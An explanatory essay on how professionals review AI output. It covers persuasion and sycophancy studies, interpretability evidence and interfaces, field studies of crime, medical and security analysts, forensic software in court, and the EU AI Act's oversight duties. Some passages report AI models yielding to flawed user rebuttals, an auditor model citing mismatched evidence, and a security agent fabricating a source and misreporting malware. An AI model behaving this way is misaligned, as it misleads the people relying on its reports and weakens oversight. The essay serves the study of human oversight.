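Larger experiments show that a conversation with an AI can change people's views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them on a political issue. Supplying many factual claims was the most effective approach, and it resembles GPT-4's first response to the consultants. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that methods that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. However, the participants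 were members of the public, and the models were instructed to persuade them. A professional who questions an analysis in her own field may be harder to persuade.

### Models that give in

Other experiments find the opposite failure. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models answered a question and then received a rebuttal from a user who favoured a different answer. When the rebuttal included full reasoning, the models switched to the user's answer 56.1% of the time on average. Among formal rebuttals, those with more reasoning caused more switching, even when the reasoning was flawed. But one casual style of challenge made the models switch 84.5% of the time on average, so their switching did not depend on the argument alone. Some of the switches were corrections, so these figures are not error rates.

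Models were also more likely to accept the rebuttal when it came as the next turn of a conversation than when they judged both answers side by side. This suggests that part of the effect comes from the model's role as the user's conversation partner.

The problem extends beyond general knowledge. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) start from evidence that persuasion can lead models to adopt false beliefs. In *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Belief Systems*, they test different persuasive strategies on factual questions, medical questions and social bias. If a clinician argues with a chatbot about a diagnosis, it could therefore end up repeating her own opinion.

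Differences between the tasks may explain why GPT-4 defended its conclusions to the consultants while the models in *Challenging the Evaluator* yielded to users. The consultants were challenging a long recommendation, so GPT-4 could concede details and keep its conclusion. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, the models had to choose between two short answers, and the user had said which one they wanted. The models and the wording of the challenges also differed, so these studies don't establish which failure a particular reviewer will encounter.

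In both cases, a reviewer learns little from whether the AI withdraws a finding when questioned. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 findings right and, when asked "Are you sure?", withdraws half of its right findings and 60% of its wrong ones. It would withdraw 51 findings, 45 of which were right. A reviewer who treated each withdrawal as an error would be wrong 88% of the time. The question would be a useful test only if the AI withdrew a far larger share of its wrong findings than of its right ones, and a reviewer can't tell from the conversation whether it does.

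### Rerunning the analysis with one choice changed

A reviewer can test how much a result depends on an analytical choice without relying on the AI's explanation. Suppose the AI reports a pay gap of zero after adjusting for department. The reviewer changes one line of the code to remove that adjustment, runs it again and gets a gap of 21.4%, which shows that the original result depended on the adjustment.

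Editing the code is better than asking the AI to redo the analysis. On a second attempt, the AI might also treat missing records differently or exclude different employees, and the reviewer would not know which change had affected the figure. An interface could prevent this by locking every choice except the one under test.

The same approach can reveal what influenced the AI's choice of method. The reviewer deletes "The board expects to see no gap" from the request and submits it again. This reverses the hint test by removing a cue that was already there. But a language model's output varies from run to run, so one repetition proves little. Suppose an AI that screens job applications recommends interviewing a candidate in 60% of runs. Two identical requests would then produce different recommendations 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Even with 50 runs of each version, a difference of less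 than about 20 percentage points could be chance.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss real causes. Suppose an AI rejects a loan applicant who has a low income and several missed payments, either of which would have been enough for it to reject her. It will still reject her if the reviewer only raises her income or only deletes the missed payments, so the reviewer could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The pay report has a similar problem, since the kind of average matters only if the analysis doesn't adjust for department. Finding such combinations takes more runs that change several things together, as in a multiverse analysis.

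Rerunning the analysis with a different choice shows whether that choice affects the result, but not whether the original choice was right. Reviewers can also test only the changes they think of. For example, a reviewer who has never considered where the department labels in the payroll data came from will not try different ones.

### Checking outside the conversation

Walsh passes on several recommendations from the persuasion-bombing research. Companies should train employees to recognise persuasive tactics and to check facts outside the chat. Employees can also ask for neutral, academic replies rather than confident narratives. Companies should also use separate "judge agents" to criticise the AI's output and raise counterpoints, even if no one suspects a problem.

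Outside checks are the most dependable option when there is a fact to check. If the AI claims that a clothing brand's sales grew by 12%, a consultant can look at the brand's accounts, and the result won't depend on how eloquently the AI defends its claim. But no outside record settles which brand deserves investment, so checking that judgment outside the chat means asking a colleague or comparing other analyses.

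Asking the AI for neutral language is easy but changes only the style. The AI could state the same wrong recommendation in a flat tone, and the consultant might find it more credible because it sounds academic. Training consultants to recognise flattery also doesn't help them tell whether the AI's answer is right.

Judge agents have the weaknesses of the AI critics described earlier, including false alarms and habits shared with the model they are judging. *Challenging the Evaluator* reports results suggesting that a reviewer who disagrees with an AI could get a better judgment by opening a new session and presenting both answers together, without revealing which is the reviewer's own, instead of continuing the argument. It would also make sense to give the judge only the claim and the evidence, without the original conversation and its rhetoric.

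### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's words are unreliable evidence of what determined its output, researchers can look at its computation instead. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion from its results on Astra and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. *White-box evidence* is information from inside a model, such as the numerical activity in its layers. Reviewers need a tool to translate these numbers before they can understand them.

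*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested whether translated evidence of this kind improves audit reports. The auditor had to read a passage of AI policy, such as an article of the EU AI Act, and identify the issue, who has which obligation, and any exceptions. The same auditor, following the same instructions, reported on each of 60 passages ten times, each time with a different kind of evidence package, for a total of 600 reports.

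The auditor was a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The internal evidence came from a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the same passages. The experiment therefore tests what an AI auditor does with readable evidence about another model's internals, not whether the auditor's own stated reasons were faithful.

Four tools supplied that evidence:

- A *sparse autoencoder* separates the model's activity into many features, each with a short label such as "transparency".
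- A *logit lens* shows which words the model leans towards at an intermediate layer.
- *Steering* pushes the activity in a chosen direction and records how the output changes.
- *Activation explanations* describe the activity in ordinary sentences. Yoo derived these from the autoencoder's labels, so they were not an independent source.

Human reviewers wrote model answers for each passage without seeing the reports, then scored 240 reports from 1 to 5. For misuse, a lower score is better. "Surface notes" are relevant sentences that simple software picked out of the passage.

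| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports based on internal evidence alone were about as correct as those based on surface notes, but they were less closely tied to the text, and reviewers found them less useful. They looked better supported because they had more citations, an average of 10.1 per report compared with 3.9. Using both kinds of evidence raised usefulness slightly. The combined evidence averaged 23 items and the surface notes only three, so the gain may come from the amount of material rather than from the internal evidence itself.

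The last row of the table is a shuffled control, in which Yoo gave the auditor internal evidence from the wrong passage, in the usual format and without a warning. The auditor still cited this evidence an average of 9.7 times per report. In 39 of the 60 reports, the findings were largely correct but the auditor cited evidence from the wrong passage to support them. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

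In one case, the passage came from Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and covered confidentiality and complaints. When the evidence was shuffled, the auditor still got much of the passage right because it could read the text, but it cited evidence about transparency from another case. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion sounded right, or only counted the citations, would have missed the mismatch.

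The misuse scale measures reliance on irrelevant internal evidence, so reports with only surface notes could hardly score above the minimum. Reports with shuffled evidence averaged the maximum, so all 60 received it, and the 39 are those that were also largely correct. The drop in correctness is more informative than the misuse scores. Compared with surface notes, shuffled evidence made the reports less correct in 54 cases and more correct in none, which means the auditor not only cited irrelevant evidence but was also misled by it.

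A separate test suggests that even the right labels would be weak evidence of what caused the model's answer. Yoo used *activation patching*, which copies part of the model's internal state from a normal run into a run with altered text and checks whether the right answer returns. For questions about whether a rule requires or permits something, two of Gemma's layers had a modest effect, restoring about 20% and 14% of the lost preference for the right answer, but no layer passed when the prompt was reworded. For questions about who holds authority, no layer passed even with the original prompt. The auditor still cited 93% of the autoencoder labels available to it, and 96% when the labels came from another passage.

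Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, and a stronger auditor might notice that its evidence doesn't match the passage. Yoo did not test whether human auditors would be fooled. A company that plans to give its auditors white-box evidence could adapt the shuffled control by including a few evidence packages from the wrong case and recording which auditors object.

### Interfaces that show a model's internals

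According to Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it switched to addressing her as a woman. She and Martin Wattenberg wondered what else a chatbot inferred about its users, so their laboratory at Harvard built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows these inferences.

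TalkTuner's dashboard sits beside a chatbot that runs on Meta's LLaMA model. It shows the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and income, with its confidence in each, and updates them during the conversation. Mentioning a transistor radio, for example, might move the age estimate to "older adult". The user can also change an internal estimate with a slider and see whether the answers change, so TalkTuner supports rerunning as well as inspection.

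Such a display could show a reviewer an assumption that appears in neither the answer nor the trace. An AI may frame its analysis of a pay gap differently if it assumes the person asking is a lawyer rather than a union official. But TalkTuner covers only a few traits that its designers chose in advance, not the choice of statistical method. Viégas and Wattenberg took the prototype to a general workshop on AI interpretability in 2025, where participants noted that some tools for reading a model's internals reflect stereotypes more than insight.

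Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, map 11 existing interfaces of this kind. Only three, TalkTuner and two versions of Neural Transparency, are for lay users. Neural Transparency shows people who set up a custom chatbot what personality traits it is likely to display. AI safety researchers and technical auditors are the main users of the other eight. Benabdallah (2026), in *Interpretative Interfaces*, plans a tool for people between these two groups, such as scientists who use language models to read and cite papers.

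| Interface | What the user can do | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner | See and change the chatbot's estimates of who they are | Chatbot users |
| Neural Transparency | See which traits a custom chatbot is likely to show | Chatbot users |
| Circuit Tracer | Follow the internal steps behind an output and alter them | AI researchers and auditors |
| Assistant Axis | Compare replies with and without a limit on how far the model drifts from its usual persona | AI researchers and auditors |
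| Benabdallah's prototype | Follow a word through the model's layers and annotate it | Scientists and other non-specialists |

There is little sign that anyone has tested these interfaces on professionals outside AI. The TalkTuner study had 19 participants, all students, and seven explicitly mentioned a greater sense of transparency. Weaver describes the students' reactions to the system but no measure of whether they judged its answers better. Benabdallah has observed how scientists read with AI, and plans workshops where scientists, educators and artists will try early prototypes. The closest comparison is the test of TalkToModel with healthcare workers, but that system explains a model by changing its inputs and doesn't show the model's internals.

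Benabdallah argues that professionals should work with a model's internals themselves, because an explanation tends to end the questioning and carries the authority of the system that produced it. She wants users to annotate a language model's layers the way readers of manuscripts wrote in the margins. Her current prototype uses GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers. The user selects a word and watches its position shift on a map as the model processes the context.

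Such a map also depends on analytical choices. A word's position in GPT-2 has hundreds of dimensions, and different methods of flattening them onto a screen can produce different pictures. Benabdallah accepts that there is no single correct view and is designing several. It is less clear how the path of one word would help a scientist judge whether the AI summarised a paper fairly.

Other tools translate a model's internal activity into sentences, which suits non-specialists better. But a second language model usually writes those sentences, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may invent descriptions the activity doesn't support. A reviewer would then be back to reading a fluent explanation without knowing whether it reflects what the model did.

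The proposal closest to professional review is Causal Auditor, a hypothetical hiring tool described by Huang and colleagues. It is meant for cases where an AI gives "limited leadership potential" as its reason for rejecting a candidate but was actually responding to a career gap or the name of a university. The reviewer would select that phrase and see which parts of the résumé and which internal features led the AI to produce it. Finding a feature for the candidate's sex would not prove bias, because a model can represent information without using it. To test whether a detail affects the assessment, the reviewer would compare two résumés that differ only in that detail, swap the corresponding internal features between them, and see whether the assessment changes.

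A recruiter can test whether a detail matters without access to the model's internals, by submitting two résumés that differ only in that detail enough times to rule out chance. If the assessments differ, the detail matters and the recruiter can question the decision. Comparing the model's internals on the two résumés would help an engineer find and fix the cause.

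## How do these interfaces fare in professional work?

An interface that helps in an experiment may do little at work, where people have habits, deadlines and other sources of information. Three studies from 2026 observed professionals doing their own work or tasks close to it: crime analysts in the UK, intensive-care doctors in the US, and security analysts at a university. The studies show what these people checked and what they accepted without checking, but none measured whether the final decisions were right.

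### Crime analysts and their own matrix

Specialists at the UK's National Crime Agency search a database of about 37,000 sexual offences by strangers for crimes that the same person may have committed. They start from one crime, list behaviours the offender might repeat, and look for them in other crimes. A shared behaviour counts for more if few other offenders show it. The agency and a team of researchers built a tool that ranks other crimes by the probability of a link. The ranking uses five features: the offender's method, the distance between the crimes, the time between them, the time of day and the victim's age. Coloured cells show how much each feature contributed to the score.

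The tool also fills in a behavioural matrix, a grid with a row for each crime and a column for each recorded behaviour. Analysts already made such grids by hand, and the grids don't use the AI's predictions.

Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, recorded the eye movements and mouse clicks of six analysts as they worked on real series of crimes. Over 16 sessions, the analysts opened the matrix 279 times. In 260 of those, they compared the starting case with just one other crime, which suggests that they were checking the AI's candidates one by one. Some analysts used the matrix much more than others. One opened it 38 times in a single session, while another opened it once in each of two sessions, for less than 20 seconds each time.

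On the tool's main screen, the analysts looked most at the case numbers, which they needed to find the files in other databases. They looked next most at distance and method, the features analysts know best and the ones that contribute most to the AI's score. The analysts stopped looking at the probabilities partway down the list but kept looking at distance and method. They may have used the AI's score to decide where to start and their own criteria after that.

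One of the charts, which compared crimes on the five features, accidentally displayed incorrect data, and participants noticed. This is an encouraging sign that they were paying attention, but Woodhams and colleagues don't report how many analysts spotted the error or how long it took.

The analysts took the shortlist on trust. The screen showed only the 20 highest-ranked crimes, and the researchers had picked series in which at least one linked crime was among them. Analysts said they normally look only at the top of such lists. If the model had ranked a linked crime 300th, checking the 20 candidates against the matrix would not have revealed it. The matrix also draws on the same records as the ranking, so a wrongly recorded behaviour would presumably distort both.

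### Doctors and the treatment they had not considered

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Later they may give diuretics to remove excess fluid. Guidelines leave many decisions about amount and timing to the doctor.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, asked 25 doctors in advanced intensive-care training to think aloud while choosing treatment for four real patients from a hospital's records. Each doctor had AI help with three of the patients. The AI found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and derived eight kinds of information from them, which fall into four groups:

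- the patient's typical and unusual features
- the risk of death or of needing vasopressors, and whether it differed by treatment
- how often other doctors had chosen a treatment, and whether they agreed
- treatment plans, either mentioned or recommended

One patient, a man in his 70s, may have had too much fluid in his body. Every AI display for his case mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those gave them. Of the six without AI, only one considered them. The comparison group was small, so the gap could be due to chance, but one doctor said they "wouldn't necessarily have thought about" diuretics unless the man's breathing had worsened. A display can influence a decision just by mentioning an option. It is unknown whether the influence was good. The doctors who had treated the man gave no fluids and kept him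 on vasopressors.

For another patient, the AI flagged a history of heart valve disease, although her latest scan had found none. The flag led four of the five doctors who saw it to look for more evidence about her heart and resolve the contradiction themselves. They decided that she could tolerate more fluid, even though the AI's figures supported giving none. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre.

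The doctors often rejected recommendations, and some questioned the analysis itself. One thought that death was the right outcome to predict, while another was more interested in how to get patients off vasopressors. Several others who were surprised by a recommended plan thought of new reasons for it and ended up agreeing. They may have learned something or just talked themselves into agreeing, but it's impossible to tell which because nobody scored the decisions. In four cases, doctors backed away from a plan after seeing that hardly anyone else had chosen it.

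Doctors were more willing to rely on figures about similar patients, which one of them called "true data". But such figures depend on analytical choices, including which patients count as similar. They can also mislead because doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively. Suppose 40 of the 100 similar patients received vasopressors and 16 of them died, while 12 of the other 60 died. The display would show a 40% risk of death with the drug and a 20% risk without it, so the drug would appear to double the risk. But if 20 of the 40 treated patients would have died without the drug, it saved four lives.

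Some doctors wanted to see the flags only after forming their own impression of the patient. That is the order that cognitive forcing imposes.

### Security analysts who rewrote the procedure

Analysts in a security operations centre investigate alerts about possible intrusions into an organisation's network. For each alert, they gather evidence from several systems, decide whether the activity is benign or malicious, and file a report. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in which two researchers worked as analysts in a university's centre. They built an AI agent that gathers the evidence and drafts the report, including a verdict and a recommended action. The agent has read-only access to the centre's systems. Six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 alerts between April and July 2026.

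The analysts could rewrite the agent's standing instructions without a programmer's help, so a correction also applied to later alerts. These instructions set the order in which the agent checks its sources, when it drops a line of inquiry, and how it lays out the report. Analysts could save several versions and switch between them. To measure how much of each draft the analyst kept, the researchers compared its words with those of the filed report. A report written from scratch still scores about 50% on this measure because it describes the same incident.

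| Instructions | Alerts | Median overlap between draft and report |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Default revised by the researchers | 15 | 94.2% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts become more comfortable with the agent's output as they shape its behaviour. But the revised default changed only the report's layout, and the overlap was nearly as high. Much of the gain may therefore come from a layout analysts prefer rather than from better investigation. People who wrote their own instructions may also have been more enthusiastic about the agent to begin with. An agent that follows an analyst's routine will also tend to miss whatever the routine misses.

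Analysts used at least part of the agent's draft in 91% of cases, but kept its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. The reported figures imply this breakdown of verdicts:

| Agent's verdict | Alerts | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – |

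Many of the changes came from analysts' local knowledge. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from a type of network tunnel that can look suspicious. Analysts knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels, but the agent had no source for that information.

In seven cases the agent judged the alert malicious and the analyst judged it benign. One was a clear mistake by the agent, which reported malware mentioned in the alert's background notes as though it were on the machine. In the other six, either verdict was defensible. In five of those, the analyst and the agent had the same facts but made different choices about how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when its traffic matched a known attack pattern.

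All 38 benign verdicts went through unchanged. Most alerts are harmless, so the verdicts may all have been correct, but any attack the agent missed would be in this group. Nobody reinvestigated the alerts, and analysts had chosen which ones to give the agent.

Analysts rarely questioned the agent in conversation. The researchers coded follow-ups as interventions on only 17 of the 108 alerts. Analysts demanded raw evidence on six alerts and asked for an explanation on one. Asking for a source exposed one fabrication, a web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result.

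### Professional scepticism

Financial auditors are supposed to work with *professional scepticism*, which international auditing standards describe as a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence. An auditor need not think a company's managers are dishonest, but she doesn't just take their word. She also gives more weight to evidence from outside the company, so a balance confirmed directly by a bank is better evidence than the company's own spreadsheet.

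The security analysts reasoned in much the same way. At first the agent reported its searches in text. One analyst insisted on repeating each search by hand, and analysts used the agent on only three alerts in the first four weeks. The researchers then had ordinary software capture a screenshot of every page the agent consulted, because the agent's language model could invent a search result in text but could not produce images. In the last four weeks, analysts used the agent on nearly half of the centre's alerts, and 90% of the reports filed after the change contained at least one of these screenshots.

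The timing fits the researchers' explanation that analysts wanted evidence they could verify quickly, but the analysts were also getting used to the agent and rewriting its instructions during the same period.

A sceptical auditor checks both whether a document is genuine and whether it supports the claim. The agent that wrongly reported malware had looked the malware up in a public database. A screenshot of that entry would be authentic, but it would show only that the malware exists, not that it was on the machine. An interface can show where evidence came from and still leave the reviewer to judge whether it supports the claim.

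### When the defence can't examine the software

An interface can only help reviewers who know that an AI system was involved. US public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, often don't know this. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 public defenders and technical or legal specialists who work with them. They asked about software that police and prosecutors use, such as facial recognition and *probabilistic genotyping*, which estimates whether a person's DNA is part of a mixture from several people.

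Some interviewees believed that police hid their use of facial recognition. The software produces a list of possible matches, an officer picks one, and a witness then identifies that person from a set of photographs. Prosecutors introduce the witness's identification as evidence, not the software's result, so defenders can't request the hearing at which they would normally challenge the software's reliability.

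Records may also be missing. One defender described a police force that had to keep only the first eight of about 200 facial recognition results. Companies withhold their source code as a trade secret, and one made experts sign an agreement that, read strictly, barred them from telling a court about a flaw without the company's permission. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) reports a case in which the vendor at first offered access to its code only on a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes.

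DNA software also depends on a choice that defenders would like to vary. Its result is a ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(DNA evidence | hypothesis 1) / P(DNA evidence | hypothesis 2)

Hypothesis 1 might be that the DNA mixture came from the defendant and two unknown people, and hypothesis 2 that it came from three unknown people. The defence might want to test a hypothesis that includes the defendant's sibling, whose DNA would be similar to the defendant's. Some interviewees had seen laboratories run only the prosecution's hypotheses. A defender can ask for another run, but one interviewee said laboratories often told the prosecutor about such requests, which could reveal the defence's strategy.

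The display of alternative analyses that suits a pay report would also suit this problem if the defence could run the software. The defence would still need someone to interpret the results. Interviewees struggled to find independent experts because many people who know the software work for its vendors or the government. They also found that jurors mistook an enormous likelihood ratio for certainty.

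Time is just as scarce. Jin and Salehi cite a 2019 report that individual defenders in New Orleans had handled more than 19,000 minor cases a year, which left about seven minutes for each client. When defenders came close to seriously challenging the evidence, prosecutors or vendors sometimes withdrew it, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. That helped the client, but nobody learned whether the software was reliable, and the next defender had to start again.

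### Testing software on cases like the defendant's

Abebe and colleagues propose a way to test such software that doesn't depend on reading its code. Reading source code can reveal programming mistakes, but it isn't a good way to learn how often the results are wrong. Published validation studies measure errors, but on samples that may differ from the one in court. The studies may not be independent either. The chief executive of one DNA program's vendor co-authored seven of eight studies of the program.

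Under their proposal, *robust adversarial testing*, the defence chooses both the test cases and the standard. Let A be the software and Q a set of test cases, or more precisely a distribution that the cases represent. The function check(A, Q) returns "pass" if the software performs acceptably on Q, and "fail" if not. Let F be a family of such distributions, each of which resembles the defendant's case in some respect. The software passes if

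check(A, Q) = pass for every Q in F

The software falls short if it does poorly on any relevant set of cases, even if its average is good.

Suppose the sample in court contains 100 picograms of DNA from four people. The defence gathers all the test samples it can find, mostly from earlier validation studies. It then selects those with four contributors, those with 95 to 105 picograms, and those with both. It also chooses a measure, such as how often the software wrongly links an innocent person to a sample, and a limit, say 5%. If the software makes 20 such mistakes in 1,000 tests, its error rate is 2%. But if eight of those mistakes fall among the 40 samples most like the defendant's, the rate for those samples is 20%, and the software would fail this test even though it would pass an ordinary validation.

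The defence could abuse this freedom by choosing only cases where the software is known to fail. Abebe and colleagues answer that courts exclude irrelevant evidence, so a prosecutor could object to an unreasonable selection. They don't say how a judge should settle such a dispute.

Narrow selections cause a subtler problem because the more factors a test sample has to match, the fewer samples remain. More than 20 factors affect how well DNA software performs, and even 20 allow 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Under the proposal, the software fails if there are too few samples to measure its performance with confidence. This puts the burden of testing on those who want to use the software, which is reasonable when someone's liberty is at stake. But a determined lawyer could keep adding factors until almost any program failed. Abebe and colleagues recognise this trade-off and say the right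 number of factors depends on the context.

The proposed method also requires a working copy of the software, suitable test data and someone to run the tests, all of which the interviewees lacked. Abebe and colleagues therefore suggest that academics prepare testing tools and sworn statements about known flaws that any defender could use, and that governments pay for technical staff in defenders' offices. They report no trial of the method in an actual case.

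### When checking costs as much as the work

Defenders lack the time to check software, and in other professions checking can use up the time that the software was meant to save. Suppose a task takes h minutes by hand. With AI, a person spends r minutes reviewing each result and has to redo a share p of them from scratch. AI saves time only if

r + p × h < h, or r < (1 − p) × h

If the task takes 15 minutes and one result in five needs redoing, the review has to take less than 12 minutes to save any time. A five-minute review brings the average down to eight minutes.

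A better interface can save time by shortening review, even if the AI doesn't improve. The security agent's screenshots spared analysts a second search, and the court assistant worked similarly by quoting the relevant line of a case file. Banstola and colleagues estimate that their security agent saved its three main users 30–50% of the time per alert. One user took a median of 7.6 minutes with the agent, compared with an estimated 15 by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, but had estimated eight minutes by hand for a routine alert and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The by-hand estimates came from memory, and the measured times include interruptions, so the true saving is uncertain.

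*Selective auditing* saves time by directing people to the results most likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI produces 100 findings, ten of them wrong, and each takes five minutes to check. Checking everything takes 500 minutes. If software flags 30 findings, including eight of the wrong ones, a reviewer who recognises every error she looks at can catch those eight in 150 minutes. If she checked 30 at random, she would catch three on average.

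The other two errors are among the 70 findings that nobody checks. Checking ten of these at random would take another 50 minutes and have about a 27% chance of catching at least one error. Random checks are still worthwhile over time because they show how often errors go unflagged.

The usefulness of these interfaces depends on which choices they flag for review. Tests of Codex on real datasets suggested that an AI's stated confidence is a weak basis for flagging. Flagging the choices on which models disagree will miss mistakes that the models share. In the security centre, reviewing only the alerts that the agent called uncertain or malicious would skip every attack that it had mistaken for harmless activity. Predicting errors also can't identify choices that are defensible but don't suit the reader's purpose, which can happen when deciding whether to adjust a pay gap for department.

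An experiment that uses an AI in place of the human auditor can measure how many errors the flags would point to, but not how people would behave. A human auditor might trust unflagged findings too much, or grow tired of false alarms and start dismissing flags without reading them.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes giving them suitable interfaces. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

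- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July delayed the duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

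Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do, but sets no minimum for how many errors they should catch. A company could give its reviewers an override button, a warning about overreliance and a clear explanation of each result, and they could still approve nearly everything. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how much time reviewers should have for each case.
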